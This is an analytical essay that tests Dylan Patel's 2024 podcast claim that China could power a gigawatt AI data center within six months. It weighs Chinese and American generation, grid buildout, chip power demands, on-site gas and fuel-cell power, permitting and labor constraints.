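# Dylan Patel's claim that China can power gigawatt AI clusters faster than the United States

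## What Patel said in October 2024

AI companies train and run their models in data centers, which are groups of buildings full of specialized chips. The largest need about a gigawatt (GW) of electricity, or a billion watts, which is Seattle's average use according to figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Few places have that much power to spare, so how fast a country can bring a gigawatt to one site has become part of the debate over whether the United States or China will lead in AI.

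Dylan Patel said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that China could build a gigawatt data center in about six months, at a time when the US had none. The episode is dated October 2, 2024, and Metacast lists it as *How the Semiconductor Industry Actually Works*.

Dylan Patel founded SemiAnalysis in 2020 as a one-man venture and still runs it. According to AI Engineer's *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research*, the firm sells research, consulting and forecasting models to AI companies, chipmakers, cloud providers and investors. Its *Datacenter Model* tracks more than 3,000 facilities. The other guest was Jon Y, who keeps his full surname private and runs Asianometry, a YouTube channel about semiconductors and business history.

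A cluster is a large group of AI chips linked so that they can work on one model. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and people in the field measure a training run by its total FLOP. IT power is what the servers alone draw, while facility power also includes cooling and conversion losses. Patel said that the big cloud companies get 900 megawatts (MW) or more of every gigawatt to their chips, but that one converted crypto-mining site in Texas with 300 MW of generation delivers only 180 to 200 MW. He did not say whether he meant IT power or facility power when he spoke of gigawatts in China.

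The last term is the grid connection, meaning the substations, transformers and lines that bring power to a site, and the approval to use them. Much of his argument is about the connection, and very little is about the price of electricity. By his rough numbers, power makes up 10% of the cost of owning a cluster and the servers about 80%, so companies will pay a lot for electricity as long as they can get it.

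### The claim and its conditions

Dwarkesh Patel opened by asking what Xi Jinping would do if he were "scaling-pilled", meaning convinced that more computing power is what makes AI better. He later asked how China would get a 10 GW data center running. Dylan Patel replied that China's supply chain adds about half of Europe's power every year. He did not vouch for the number ("some absurd statistic"), but Xinhua's *China's installed power generation capacity up 14.6 pct in 2024* (2025) shows that the growth is very fast. He said that because China is always building substations and power plants, it has no trouble concentrating power in one place, which American companies struggle to do. He said of a gigawatt site that "China could just build it in six months, I think", near the Three Gorges Dam or in many other places.

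Dylan Patel gave no schedule to support the six-month figure, and it is unclear whether he was counting from an empty field or from a site that already had a substation. When Dwarkesh Patel asked how long the world's biggest AI data center would take if China started that day, Dylan Patel talked instead about whether outsiders would notice. It seems best to treat the figure as an informed guess.

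For comparison, Epoch AI gives a timeline of about two years for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, but also cites a reported 122 days for xAI's first Colossus cluster in Memphis. xAI used an existing factory and trucked in gas generators. The cluster had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would need 120 to 140 MW by Patel's figures. So a few months can be enough for the building and the chips where power is available. The bold part of Patel's claim is that China would have power available for a cluster seven or eight times as large.

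Patel doubted that anyone abroad would notice such a project, since a gigawatt is "like a drop in the bucket" beside China's other construction. Epoch AI thinks the cooling equipment would reveal a site. If power is no obstacle, chips are where other countries can hold China back. Patel said that China faced no restriction on power or data centers, while "Western" chip manufacturing, counting Taiwan, was far larger than China's, especially at the leading edge.

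Patel's six-month figure assumed a Chinese leader who believed in scaling and sent the country's AI chips to one place. He said this had not happened, adding, "China just clearly is still not scale-pilled in my view". The chips were going to many companies. American labs were training on clusters of 100,000 chips, and no Chinese company had publicly matched that. The best Chinese models seemed to come from a firm with 10,000 to 16,000. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* supports this account, reporting that China added at least a million AI chips in 2024, about 70% from Nvidia and 30% from Huawei, which in theory was enough for several clusters of 100,000.

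Jon Y doubted that pooling would go well. He said one enormous project would attract attention, and an enemy could slip in malicious software that makes chips fail during a training run. Patel thought it would not be that simple, because the operators could cut the system off from outside networks. Jon Y also had a political worry, that putting a bureaucrat in charge of everything would give the whole national effort a single point of failure. Patel largely agreed. He had just asked whether centralizing would crush companies like DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab that was doing well without obvious state direction, and he accepted that fewer independent teams would make fewer discoveries about how to use computing power efficiently. He still thought the gains from scale were "immense". The conversation did not settle which effect is larger.

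### How many chips a gigawatt takes

Pooling matters to the claim because a gigawatt can power a very large number of chips. Patel put an H100's power draw at 700 watts by itself and 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts (kW) all-in, and that of Nvidia's next generation at about 2 kW all-in.

The chip Nvidia could legally sell to China was the H20, a cut-down relative of the H100. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* gives its power rating as 400 watts. Patel gave no figure for its total power including overhead. If the overhead shrinks in proportion to the chip's power, the total is 0.7 to 0.8 kW, and if the overhead stays the same, it is 0.9 to 1.1 kW. TechNode's *Nvidia may earn $12 billion from shipping one million H20 AI chips* (2024) puts the H20's AI performance at less than 15% of the H100's. The last column below converts each gigawatt into H100-equivalents,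 using 15% for the H20 and Patel's estimate that the newer chips are two to three times as fast as the H100.

| Chip | All-in power per chip | Chips per gigawatt | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.2–1.4 kW | 710,000–830,000 | 710,000–830,000 |
| Next Nvidia generation | 2 kW | 500,000 | 1.0–1.5 million |
| H20 | 0.7–1.1 kW | 0.9–1.5 million | 140,000–220,000 |

Patel said that China was receiving more than a million foreign chips a year, nearly all of them H20s. That matches his firm's forecast, which TechNode reported in July 2024. A gigawatt site would therefore take about a year of China's legal chip imports. If Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and the other buyers each kept their share, none would have nearly enough to fill the site.

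Such a site would also have much less training capacity than an American one of the same size. A gigawatt of H20s has a fifth to a quarter of the training capacity of a gigawatt of H100s, and perhaps a seventh of that of a gigawatt of the newer chips. The comparison is more favorable to China for running finished models. Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (2023) that one of the chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at this. But the podcast discussion was mostly about training.

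This makes some of his other statements hard to reproduce. Patel agreed that China could release a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by 2026 and be working on one of 10²⁸, using only foreign chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and Chip Chatter's *My takes on Dwarkesh's chip questions* estimates that training uses about 40% of this. On those numbers, a million H20s could feasibly reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over six months, but 10²⁸ would take more than five years, which is too long. Several years of pooled imports, or better chips, would shorten the 10²⁸ run.

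He also said that pooled foreign chips could match any single American lab in 2025 and 2026. Yet he expected the largest US cluster, possibly spread over several sites, to reach a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s. Smuggled chips would add to that, but he called the amount "quite small".

His most speculative remark was that there was "a possibility" that by 2028 or 2029 China could deliver more FLOP to a single model than the US, and that it might reach 10³⁰ first. He reasoned that nobody in the US seemed to be attempting a 10 GW data center even for 2027–28, that China could build one, and that China would probably centralize sooner than the West. The 10³⁰ covers all the computing that goes into a model, including generating its training data, but Chip Chatter noted that it was still above what Epoch AI had recently estimated. The conjecture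 also depends on China having the chips to fill 10 GW, and the table gives a sense of how demanding that is.

### The Bitcoin and aluminum examples

Patel gave two examples of how much power China already concentrates in one place. Neither is right as he stated it.

The first was an estimate of about 10 GW of Bitcoin mining around the Three Gorges Dam. The dam's nameplate capacity, the most it can produce at one moment, is 22.5 GW, but it was designed to generate 88.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year (CGTN, 2023), an average of about 10 GW. Mining on that scale would have needed the dam's entire average output. It would also have been nearly all the Bitcoin mining in the world, which *Bitcoin electricity consumption* (Neumueller, 2023) puts at 89.0 TWh for 2021, again about 10 GW on average. A higher estimate, from the research firm Rystad Energy, puts mining in China alone at 86 TWh in 2020 (Fortune,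 2021), and Patel may have had this number in mind. But it covers the whole country, and 63% of that electricity came from coal.

Most of the hydropowered mines were in Sichuan, upriver from the dam, which is in Hubei. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, found that Sichuan had 61.1% of China's mining at the height of the 2020 rainy season. China then had around two-thirds of the world's mining, so Sichuan had about 40% of the world total, or some 4 GW even at the 2021 level. The mining was also spread across many sites. Caixin's *The Fall of China's Last Bitcoin Mining Haven* (2021) describes a businessman with more than ten mining farms in Sichuan. Insiders said these farms used an eighth of the electricity that went to mining in the province, which works out at 50 MW or less per farm on average.

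SemiAnalysis' *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* explains that chips for training generally have to sit close together to exchange data quickly, whereas Bitcoin machines can work far apart. Miners could also follow cheap power, which an AI cluster cannot do. Rauchs documents how miners moved their machines between Sichuan in the rainy season and Xinjiang in the dry season. Later in the episode, Patel dismissed the idea of running an AI cluster only when the sun shines, because the chips cost too much to leave idle.

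When Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on the dam, Dylan Patel broadened his claim to a region with coal, solar and wind as well as hydropower. That version is much easier to defend. Sichuan did supply gigawatts to a new industry, cryptocurrency mining, within a few years, but the state then cut off the power almost overnight. Caixin reports that a provincial notice of June 18, 2021 shut one mining farm with 80,000 machines the next evening and ordered 25 other projects to close.

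His second example was an aluminum plant that he thought was the world's largest and said drew more than 5 GW. He suggested that China could turn it over to AI and "spawn like 10 other aluminum mills" to replace the lost metal. The nearest match seems to be the Weiqiao group in Shandong, part of China Hongqiao. SMM's *Weiqiao Aluminum & Electricity Expands Capacity Rapidly* (2017) puts the capacity of its own power plants at 8.73 GW (the article prints the wrong unit), but that figure covers the whole company. A single smelter drawing 5 GW would make over 3 million tonnes a year, at about 13.5 megawatt-hours per tonne. Mission Possible Partnership's *China Hongqiao Group* lists the company's new smelters in Yunnan at about 2 million tonnes each, which implies around 3 GW per smelter. This is less than Patel said but still enough for a very large data center.

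Replacing the lost aluminum would be harder than he implied. Mining Weekly's *Capped at home, China extends its aluminium dominance abroad* (2026) reports that China has capped its smelting capacity at 45 million tonnes since 2017, and that producers have raised output to the limit and now invest abroad. A leader set on an AI program could lift the cap. But Beijing imposed it when a rush of new smelters was straining the power system, which casts some doubt on the idea that China can always add more power.

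### What he expected of the United States

In the same conversation, Patel gave reasons for optimism about American power. He expected Microsoft to have a one-gigawatt site in 2026, within a group of sites totaling well over 2 GW. Data centers used only 4–5% of US electricity, he said, so the difficulty was getting power to particular places. Makers of transformers and substation equipment had weakened through years of flat demand, but with orders pouring in they might raise output by 50% in the first year and triple it in the next. He thought the industry would recover "much faster than people realize", over six months to three years. Three years would end in October 2027, so if he was right about the recovery, the American shortage behind his 2028–29 conjecture should have eased by the time China could make use of it.

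## The case that China can supply the power faster

Patel assumed that China has spare electricity and is always building the equipment to deliver it. Official figures for 2025 largely support him, and China's lead in new capacity has grown since he spoke.

### Generation and new capacity

China generated 10,575 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). That was 2.4 times the American total of 4,430 TWh, which Peterson (2026) reported for the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) in *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again*.

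The gap in new capacity is far wider. China added 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind in 2025, according to National Energy Administration figures in pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). The China Electricity Council, the power industry's association, puts additions from all sources at 550 GW in its annual report, translated in Zhitong Finance's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026). The EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) puts US additions at 53 GW. That figure includes 15 GW of batteries, which store power but do not generate it, and omits rooftop solar. The Chinese total excludes another 62 GW of storage.

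The 2024 additions in the table come from *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently* by Rui Ma. Her summary dates them to 2023, but the Chinese article she translated shows they are for 2024. The 2024 generation figures follow from the official growth rates.

| | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, 2024 | 10,090 TWh | 4,310 TWh | 2.3 |
| Generation, 2025 | 10,575 TWh | 4,430 TWh | 2.4 |
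| New capacity, 2024 | 429 GW | 51 GW | 8 |
| New capacity, 2025 | 550 GW | 53 GW | 10 |

In *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划*, its power-system plan for 2026–2030, the Chinese government aims to keep expanding capacity, from 3,890 GW to 5,400 GW. Yew and Wen (2026) point out in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* that this increase of about 1,500 GW is more than the European Union's entire capacity.

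Patel's remark that China adds "as much power as like half of Europe every year" was at most somewhat exaggerated if he meant nameplate capacity. The EU has less than 1,500 GW, so China's additions were at least 29% of the EU total in 2024 and at least 37% in 2025. If he meant electricity generated, his estimate was far too high. Chinese output rose by 488 TWh in 2025, about an eighth of the EU's annual consumption, which Xinhua's *Renewables account for over 60 pct of China's power capacity in 2025* (2026) puts at about 3,800 TWh.

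### How China gets power to a site

David Fishman, an analyst of Chinese electricity, attributes the lead to decades of deliberate overbuilding. He told Roytburg (2025), in *AI experts return from China stunned*, that the Chinese state sets long-term policy and then directs money to power projects before the demand arrives, accepting that some projects will fail. American projects depend more on private investors, who mostly want their money back in three to five years, but a power project can take a decade to build and pay off.

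China's three big grid companies are state-owned and can accept low returns. By the Council's figures, they made 155 billion yuan on revenue of 4.95 trillion yuan in 2025, a margin of about 3%. Grid investment that year was 640 billion yuan, and much of it went to the kind of equipment a data center needs. The capacity of large public substations (220 kilovolts and above) grew by 6.4% to 6.2 billion kilovolt-amperes. The increase was about 370 million kilovolt-amperes, or roughly a million a day, and a million is about enough to serve one gigawatt. Electricity usually passes through several substations before it reaches a user, so this is not enough for a new gigawatt site every day. It still supports Patel's point about constant substation building more directly than the generation totals do.

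Much of the new wind and solar capacity is in the north and west, while the largest users are in the east. China links them with ultra-high-voltage lines, which run at 800 kilovolts or more because higher voltages lose less power over long distances. A single direct-current line of this kind can carry around 8 GW. China had 43 ultra-high-voltage lines in service by July 2026, according to *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The state broadcaster CCTV (2026) reports that 15 more direct-current lines will enter service by 2030, with total grid investment of over 5 trillion yuan.

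The government also encourages companies to put data centers, especially those for training, in western regions with cheap wind and solar power and send the results east over fiber-optic cable, under a policy known as "Eastern Data, Western Computing". China Daily's *China's strong power capacity fuels AI boom* (2026) reports that Wang Hongzhi, head of the National Energy Administration, has said China will match its national computing hubs with large renewable bases in the west. Under the power-system plan, officials are to choose sites for computing and power projects together, and some data centers may connect directly to wind and solar farms. Li reports that at one conference in August 2026, two cities in Inner Mongolia signed agreements with companies for 13 projects, including computing centers and equipment factories, worth 136 billion yuan in total.

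Finally, China manufactures much of the hardware itself. Its factories made 371 GW of generating equipment in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China. That is seven times the capacity the US added to its grid from all sources. The evidence is less direct for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between the power plant and the user. Wen Yonggang, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Yew and Wen that the US does not make enough transformers and depends heavily on imports, including from China.

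### What American developers wait for

In the US, a developer may have to wait for each of these. Yew and Wen cite International Energy Agency estimates that a transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and that waits for critical grid components have doubled in three years. The Arizona Daily Star reports that the EIA has noted a pause in connecting new projects to the grid in Texas, one of the main states for new data centers.

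A widely quoted statistic probably makes the American problem look worse than it is. Li cites an analysis by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which expects US grid operators to serve only about 28% of the more than 1,000 GW of connections that data centers have requested. But 1,000 GW is about twice the combined average output of all US power plants. Developers cannot seriously intend to build all of it, and 28% would still be 280 GW. The requests are evidence that the queue is crowded, but weaker evidence of how long a well-funded project has to wait.

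The size of the data center also matters. In the article that Ma translated, John Ketchum, who runs the utility NextEra, describes a 1 GW data center as manageable, but says 5 GW takes "a lot of work" and 10 GW is harder still. If he is right, China's advantage should be much greater for the 10 GW site that Patel speculated about than for the 1 GW site in his six-month claim.

Ma, who founded the media company Tech Buzz China, also toured China's AI hubs in the summer of 2025. "Everywhere we went, people treated energy availability as a given," she wrote afterwards, and she described power for data centers there as a "solved problem". In her later article she added the qualification "at least for the near term". She told Roytburg that she is not an energy expert, and people showing visitors around have reason to sound confident. Her account is useful evidence of whether developers worry about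 power, which national statistics cannot measure, but it gives no example of how long a large site waited for its connection.

### What the new capacity produces

Four-fifths of China's new capacity is wind and solar, which on average produce far less than their nameplate capacity. The table below shows each source's capacity factor in China for 2025, which is its average output divided by its average nameplate capacity over the year. The figures are calculated from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's totals. Additions other than wind and solar are net of closures, so the total is slightly below 550 GW.

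| Source | New capacity, 2025 | Capacity factor | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 GW | 13% | 41 GW |
| Wind | 119 GW | 22% | 26 GW |
| Thermal, mostly coal | 91 GW | 48% | 44 GW |
| Hydropower and nuclear | 14 GW | 44% | 6 GW |
| Total | 539 GW | 22% | 117 GW |

A year of record construction gives China about 117 GW of average output if the new plants run like the existing ones. Actual output rose by less in 2025, by 488 TWh, or an average of 56 GW. The increase was smaller partly because new plants ran for only part of the year and partly because thermal plants ran less.

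American electricity output rose by about 121 TWh, or 14 GW on average. China therefore added about four times as much electricity as the United States, but ten times as much nameplate capacity.

Much of the difference comes from how well the new plants perform. US wind and solar output grew by 88 TWh in 2025, or 10 GW on average, according to the EIA's *Wind and solar generated a record 17% of U.S. electricity in 2025* (2026). Developers added at most 33 GW of large wind and solar plants that year. Chinese wind and solar output grew by about 465 TWh, or 53 GW on average, in a year when China added 434 GW. The comparison is rough, since weather and the previous year's construction also affect the totals, but a new gigawatt of capacity seems to generate more than twice as much electricity in the US as in China.

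The nameplate lead is also likely to shrink in 2026. Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026) reports that in July the Council expected China to add about 400 GW over the year. American developers planned to add 86 GW, but they tend to miss such targets. In mid-2025 they planned to add 64 GW that year (EIA, 2025) but delivered 53 GW. If they fall short by the same proportion in 2026, China would add between five and six times as much capacity as the United States.

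### How much is left for data centers

Other users took nearly all of China's extra electricity in 2025. Consumption rose by about 500 TWh, slightly more than output did. The Council attributes 48% of the increase to industry and construction, 31% to services (which include data centers) and 19% to households.

Most of the spare energy is in coal plants. Thermal output fell by 0.7% in 2025 although thermal capacity grew by 6.3%, and the plants ran at only 48% of capacity. Raising this to 51% would supply about 45 GW more on average. Fishman told Roytburg that using idle coal plants for AI was "not preferable" but "doable". It would conflict with the government's plan to reduce coal generation, and powering a gigawatt site all year would emit about 7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at the current average rate for Chinese thermal power. A leader determined to win an AI race would probably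 accept these drawbacks.

It is harder to determine how much of this power is available at the busiest hours. Fishman said that China keeps 80–100% more capacity than it needs, compared with about 15% on American grids. Nameplate figures suggest an even larger margin, since China had 3,890 GW at the end of 2025 and a record summer peak of 1,508 GW. But that capacity includes solar panels, which produce nothing on a hot evening. Thermal, hydropower and nuclear plants total 2,050 GW, 36% above the peak, and some of them are always under repair or short of water.

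China's margin looks smaller by the government's own measure. Its power-system plan puts the country's "supply adequacy" below 1.1 in 2025 and sets a binding target of more than 1.1 for 2030. The plan does not define the term. If it means dependable supply divided by peak demand, as seems likely, China's true margin was under 10%, smaller than the American one. The Council's forecast for 2026 fits this reading. Liao (2026), in *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*, reports that the Council expected over 400 GW of new plants to add only about 100 GW of effective capacity, roughly the same as the growth in peak demand. It also expected tight summer supply in some provinces of southwestern, eastern and central China, the last of which is the region where Patel imagined his data center, at the Three Gorges Dam.

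One gigawatt is less than 0.1% of China's peak demand, though, so even a tight margin would not stop a single site that Beijing wanted. The authorities could give it priority and cut off other users, as Sichuan cut off its Bitcoin miners. The margin would matter more if several sites like this drew on the same provincial grid.

China also wastes electricity that data centers might use. When wind and solar farms produce more than the grid can take, operators turn them down, which is called curtailment. The government's target is to use about 90% of what these farms could produce, though it is as low as 85% in some regions. At 2025 levels of output, curtailing a tenth would waste about 256 TWh a year, an average of 29 GW. But the surplus is intermittent, and an AI cluster runs day and night. Supplying an average of one gigawatt takes about 8 GW of solar panels or 4.5 GW of wind turbines at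 Chinese capacity factors, plus storage or a grid connection for the hours when they fall short.

Long-distance lines only partly solve the problem. China sent 998 TWh between regions in 2025, just under a tenth of its consumption, and its direct-current lines ran at about 52% of capacity. A data center in the west wouldn't need a long line, but it would still need backup.

Even after all these deductions, China has more room for AI than the US does. Li cites official projections that Chinese data centers' electricity use will rise from 170 TWh in 2025 to about 800 TWh in 2030, an average increase of 126 TWh a year. That is about a quarter of the growth in Chinese output in 2025. A Beijing Institute of Technology projection in China Daily is lower, at 526 TWh in 2030, and would require about 15% of that growth each year. For the US, Li cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures that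 rise from 192 TWh in 2024 to 649 TWh in 2030. The average increase is 76 TWh a year, or more than 60% of the growth in American output in 2025.

Ma quotes a more extreme estimate from the bank Macquarie that AI through 2030 will need only 1–5% of the power China added over the previous five years, compared with 50–70% in the US. The US range agrees with the laboratory's projection. The Chinese range looks too low if it refers to electricity, because consumption grew by about 2,850 TWh over those five years and the official projection for data centers equals 22% of that growth. Macquarie may have compared AI's needs with nameplate capacity, or left out data centers that do other work.

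### From a national surplus to a single site

China can therefore find a gigawatt more easily than the US can, which is the sounder half of Patel's claim. The other half is that a data center using that power could be ready in six months. National totals are poor evidence for this because they measure how much China completes in a year, not how long each project takes. A country with enough substations under construction at once could finish a million kilovolt-amperes of capacity every day even if each substation took two years.

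Waiting for a long-distance power line can also take years in China. The country's power-system plan for 2026–2030 calls for faster completion of lines that the government approved under its 2021–2025 plan. A data center that had to wait for one of these lines would miss a six-month deadline by a wide margin.

The six-month schedule is much more plausible where a grid connection already exists, such as at an aluminum smelter the state is willing to close or beside a power plant with spare substation capacity. On empty land, the builders would also need a high-voltage line and a large substation, so the schedule would depend on how quickly a Chinese grid company can finish those for one customer.

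## The case that the US can find the power it needs

American companies can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity, and Dylan Patel expects many to do so. He sounded fairly relaxed about American power in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, his 2026 return to Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. When Dwarkesh Patel suggested that power could grow arbitrarily, Dylan Patel replied, "Not arbitrarily, but yes." He expected the supply of chipmaking machines to be the main limit on AI by 2030.

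This is consistent with his 2024 claim that China can get power faster, since the US could be slower and still get enough. He had also predicted in 2024 that American suppliers would recover within three years. But the claim matters less if chips run out before power does, because a country that can connect a gigawatt in six months would then gain little from its speed.

Patel estimated that the US would add about 20 GW of data center IT capacity in 2026, or 24 to 26 GW with cooling and other losses. Average US electricity output rose by 14 GW in 2025, and the new sites would use nearly twice that if they ran constantly at full power. His estimate also looks high compared with Epoch AI's, which expected all AI data centers in the US to use 20 to 30 GW in total by late 2027. Patel may have included data centers that aren't used for AI.

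### Ways around the grid

The most efficient gas plants are combined-cycle plants, in which the exhaust of a gas turbine boils water for a steam turbine. Only three companies make the large turbines they need. Patel proposed using other generators, even inefficient ones. Manufacturers can adapt jet engines to make electricity on the ground. Reciprocating engines, which have pistons like a truck's, can be as large as those that drive cargo ships. Fuel cells turn natural gas into electricity chemically, without burning it. He thought each of these could supply tens of gigawatts, and that by the end of the decade about half of new data center capacity would use power generated on site.

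The costs and waiting times below are from December 2025. All come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) except the cost of combined-cycle plants, which Dwarkesh Patel quoted on the podcast.

| Equipment | Cost per kW | Wait for delivery | Time to install |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-derived turbines | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks |
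| Small industrial turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Weeks, if truck-mounted |
| Reciprocating engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months for larger ones |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | Not given | Weeks |
| Large combined-cycle plants | About $1,500 | Until 2028–29 or later | About 2 years |

A company that ordered new equipment would wait a year or more for it, except perhaps for fuel cells. Turbines have since become even scarcer. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that turbine makers are sold out until after 2030 and that buyers are turning to engines. The fastest American projects avoided the wait by renting generators, which works only while there are generators available to rent. xAI's first Memphis cluster started up four months after the first of its rented generators arrived,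 according to the energy data firm Cleanview.

Solar with batteries is less proven as the main supply for a data center. Some places have plenty of solar power. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* reports that peak solar output on the main Texas grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025. Holbrook and colleagues describe a small data center in Nevada that has run since 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. It had power 99.2% of the time over seven months, compared with an average of 99.93% for the US grid. A gigawatt version would need a lot of land and storage.

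The largest source of power Patel named is the existing grid. Utilities build enough plants to meet demand on the hottest days of the year, and much of that capacity sits idle the rest of the time. If batteries or rarely used "peaker" plants covered the peak hours, he said, data centers could take 20% of a grid of roughly one terawatt, or 200 GW. His description of the peak implies a smaller figure. He put it at 10–20% above average demand, and American plants produced about 506 GW on average in 2025, so the gap would be 50 to 100 GW. The true peak may be further above the average than he said. Even 50 GW would cover about two years of growth at the rate he gave.

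He admitted that the regulation would be difficult, but Texas has made a start. Holbrook and colleagues report that by May 2026 regulators there had approved two arrangements in which a data center draws on an existing power plant. Within 30 minutes of an order from the grid operator, the data center must cut its use or switch to backup power, and the plant must return its full output to the grid.

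Most on-site generation is still on order. Holbrook and colleagues, who work at Patel's firm, count 75 GW of binding orders for AI data centers, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. Earlier in the year, Patel had spoken of "hundreds of gigawatts of orders", but he may have been including looser commitments. Only about 3 GW of American IT capacity will run on on-site power by the end of 2026. That figure can't be compared directly with the orders, because a site needs far more generating capacity than IT power. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is to have 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of IT power, because the engines must also run the cooling on hot days and some must be kept in reserve. At that ratio, the orders would support about 46 GW of IT power, or 15 times what will be running at the end of 2026.

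### Why AI companies can pay for expensive power

Operators can tolerate expensive power because it is a small part of a cluster's cost. In 2024 Patel put power's share at about 10%. In 2026 he estimated that an H100 costs $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and that doubling the price of power would raise this to $1.50. By his earlier figures an H100 draws 1.2 to 1.4 kW all-in, so the extra ten cents implies a starting price of 7 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. He had seen AI labs sign contracts for these chips at up to $2.40 an hour, and at that rate an operator could pay much more for power and still make a profit.

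A company facing a wait of years for the grid has good reason to buy its own off-grid power plant, because the delay would cost much more in lost revenue than the plant. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of AI capacity earns a cloud company $10–12 billion a year in revenue. Holbrook and colleagues' figures put the cost of an off-grid plant for a gigawatt of IT power at about $5 billion before fuel, which is roughly five to six months of that revenue.

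Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) also concludes that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. That March, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had argued nearly the opposite in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, which calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* similarly argues that a data center can be running in a year, while the infrastructure to power it could take a decade.

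Much of this disagreement is about whether spending more can get a data center powered sooner. Paying more may not help much if a developer has to wait for transmission lines, but it often helps with on-site generation. The orders since 2025 suggest that AI companies agree with Epoch AI, though they can also run into problems that are harder to solve with money.

### What slows American projects

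Air permits are one of these problems. Under federal rules, a typical gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant in a year must go through a full review, which can add years. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that about 259 MW of gas generation with good pollution controls would reach this limit for nitrogen oxides if it ran all year. A gigawatt plant would emit about four times the limit.

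Developers can choose a state with looser permitting rules. For Colossus 2, its second Memphis site, xAI put the turbines across the border in Mississippi, which let them run for up to 12 months as "temporary" units without an air permit. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. Opponents are challenging the temporary exemption in federal court.

Project Jupiter, a site in New Mexico that Oracle is developing for OpenAI, has had a much harder time. In November 2025, its developers applied for two gas plants, each designed to stay just under the 250-ton limit, with one application asking for a cap of 248.9 tons. The state objected that it could not enforce limits so close to the threshold, and the public sent in about 7,155 comments. In April 2026 the developers withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which would cut nitrogen oxides by about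 92%. The state's supreme court paused the new permit proceedings in August. The gas pipeline is also late, and Holbrook and colleagues don't expect the site's full 2.45 GW of generation until mid-2028.

Patel gave the example of ship engines, which he said Nebius, a cloud company, was using to power a Microsoft data center in New Jersey. But by September 2026, permit delays had forced Nebius to switch to fuel cells there, according to Holbrook and colleagues.

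Dylan Patel called labor a "humongous constraint". Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the Abilene site had about 5,000 workers for 1.2 GW, so building 100 GW at once would take around 400,000. Dylan Patel's firm expects the US to be short 288,000 workers in 2027. It proposes assembling more of each data center in factories, which Holbrook and colleagues say cuts on-site labor by about 63%. Dylan Patel expects many of those factories to be in Korea, Southeast Asia and China, so the US may depend partly on Chinese industry to keep up.

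On-site power doesn't remove the need for grid equipment either. The Information reported that the Texas grid could supply only eight of a possible 20 buildings at Abilene until new lines were ready. It also reported that an OpenAI manager had found transformers so hard to get that the company almost considered assembling its own.

Local opposition can delay even the cleaner projects. Fuel cells pollute the air much less than turbines or engines, but Holbrook and colleagues report that in November 2025 the city of Hilliard, Ohio, appealed the air permit for fuel cells at an Amazon data center.

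Patel responds to such difficulties by arguing that America has 50 states and many small jurisdictions, and that developers can "get away with" more in rural Texas. This is probably enough for a few gigawatt-scale sites, but it may not be enough if the country has to find room for 20 GW or more every year.

### What each country has built

By late 2026 the US had AI sites of about a gigawatt, the size Patel was talking about. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with 1,037 MW of IT power in November. Colossus 2 had 946 MW and Abilene had 824 MW. To estimate facility power, Epoch AI usually multiplies IT power by 1.2 or 1.4, depending on the company. That puts New Carlisle and Colossus 2 well above a gigawatt of facility power and Abilene at about a gigawatt. The estimates are rough, and about four in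 five fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Such sites usually take well over six months. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the large sites that Epoch AI tracks. Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing or construction until the site reaches a gigawatt of facility power, which is easier to reach than a gigawatt of IT power.

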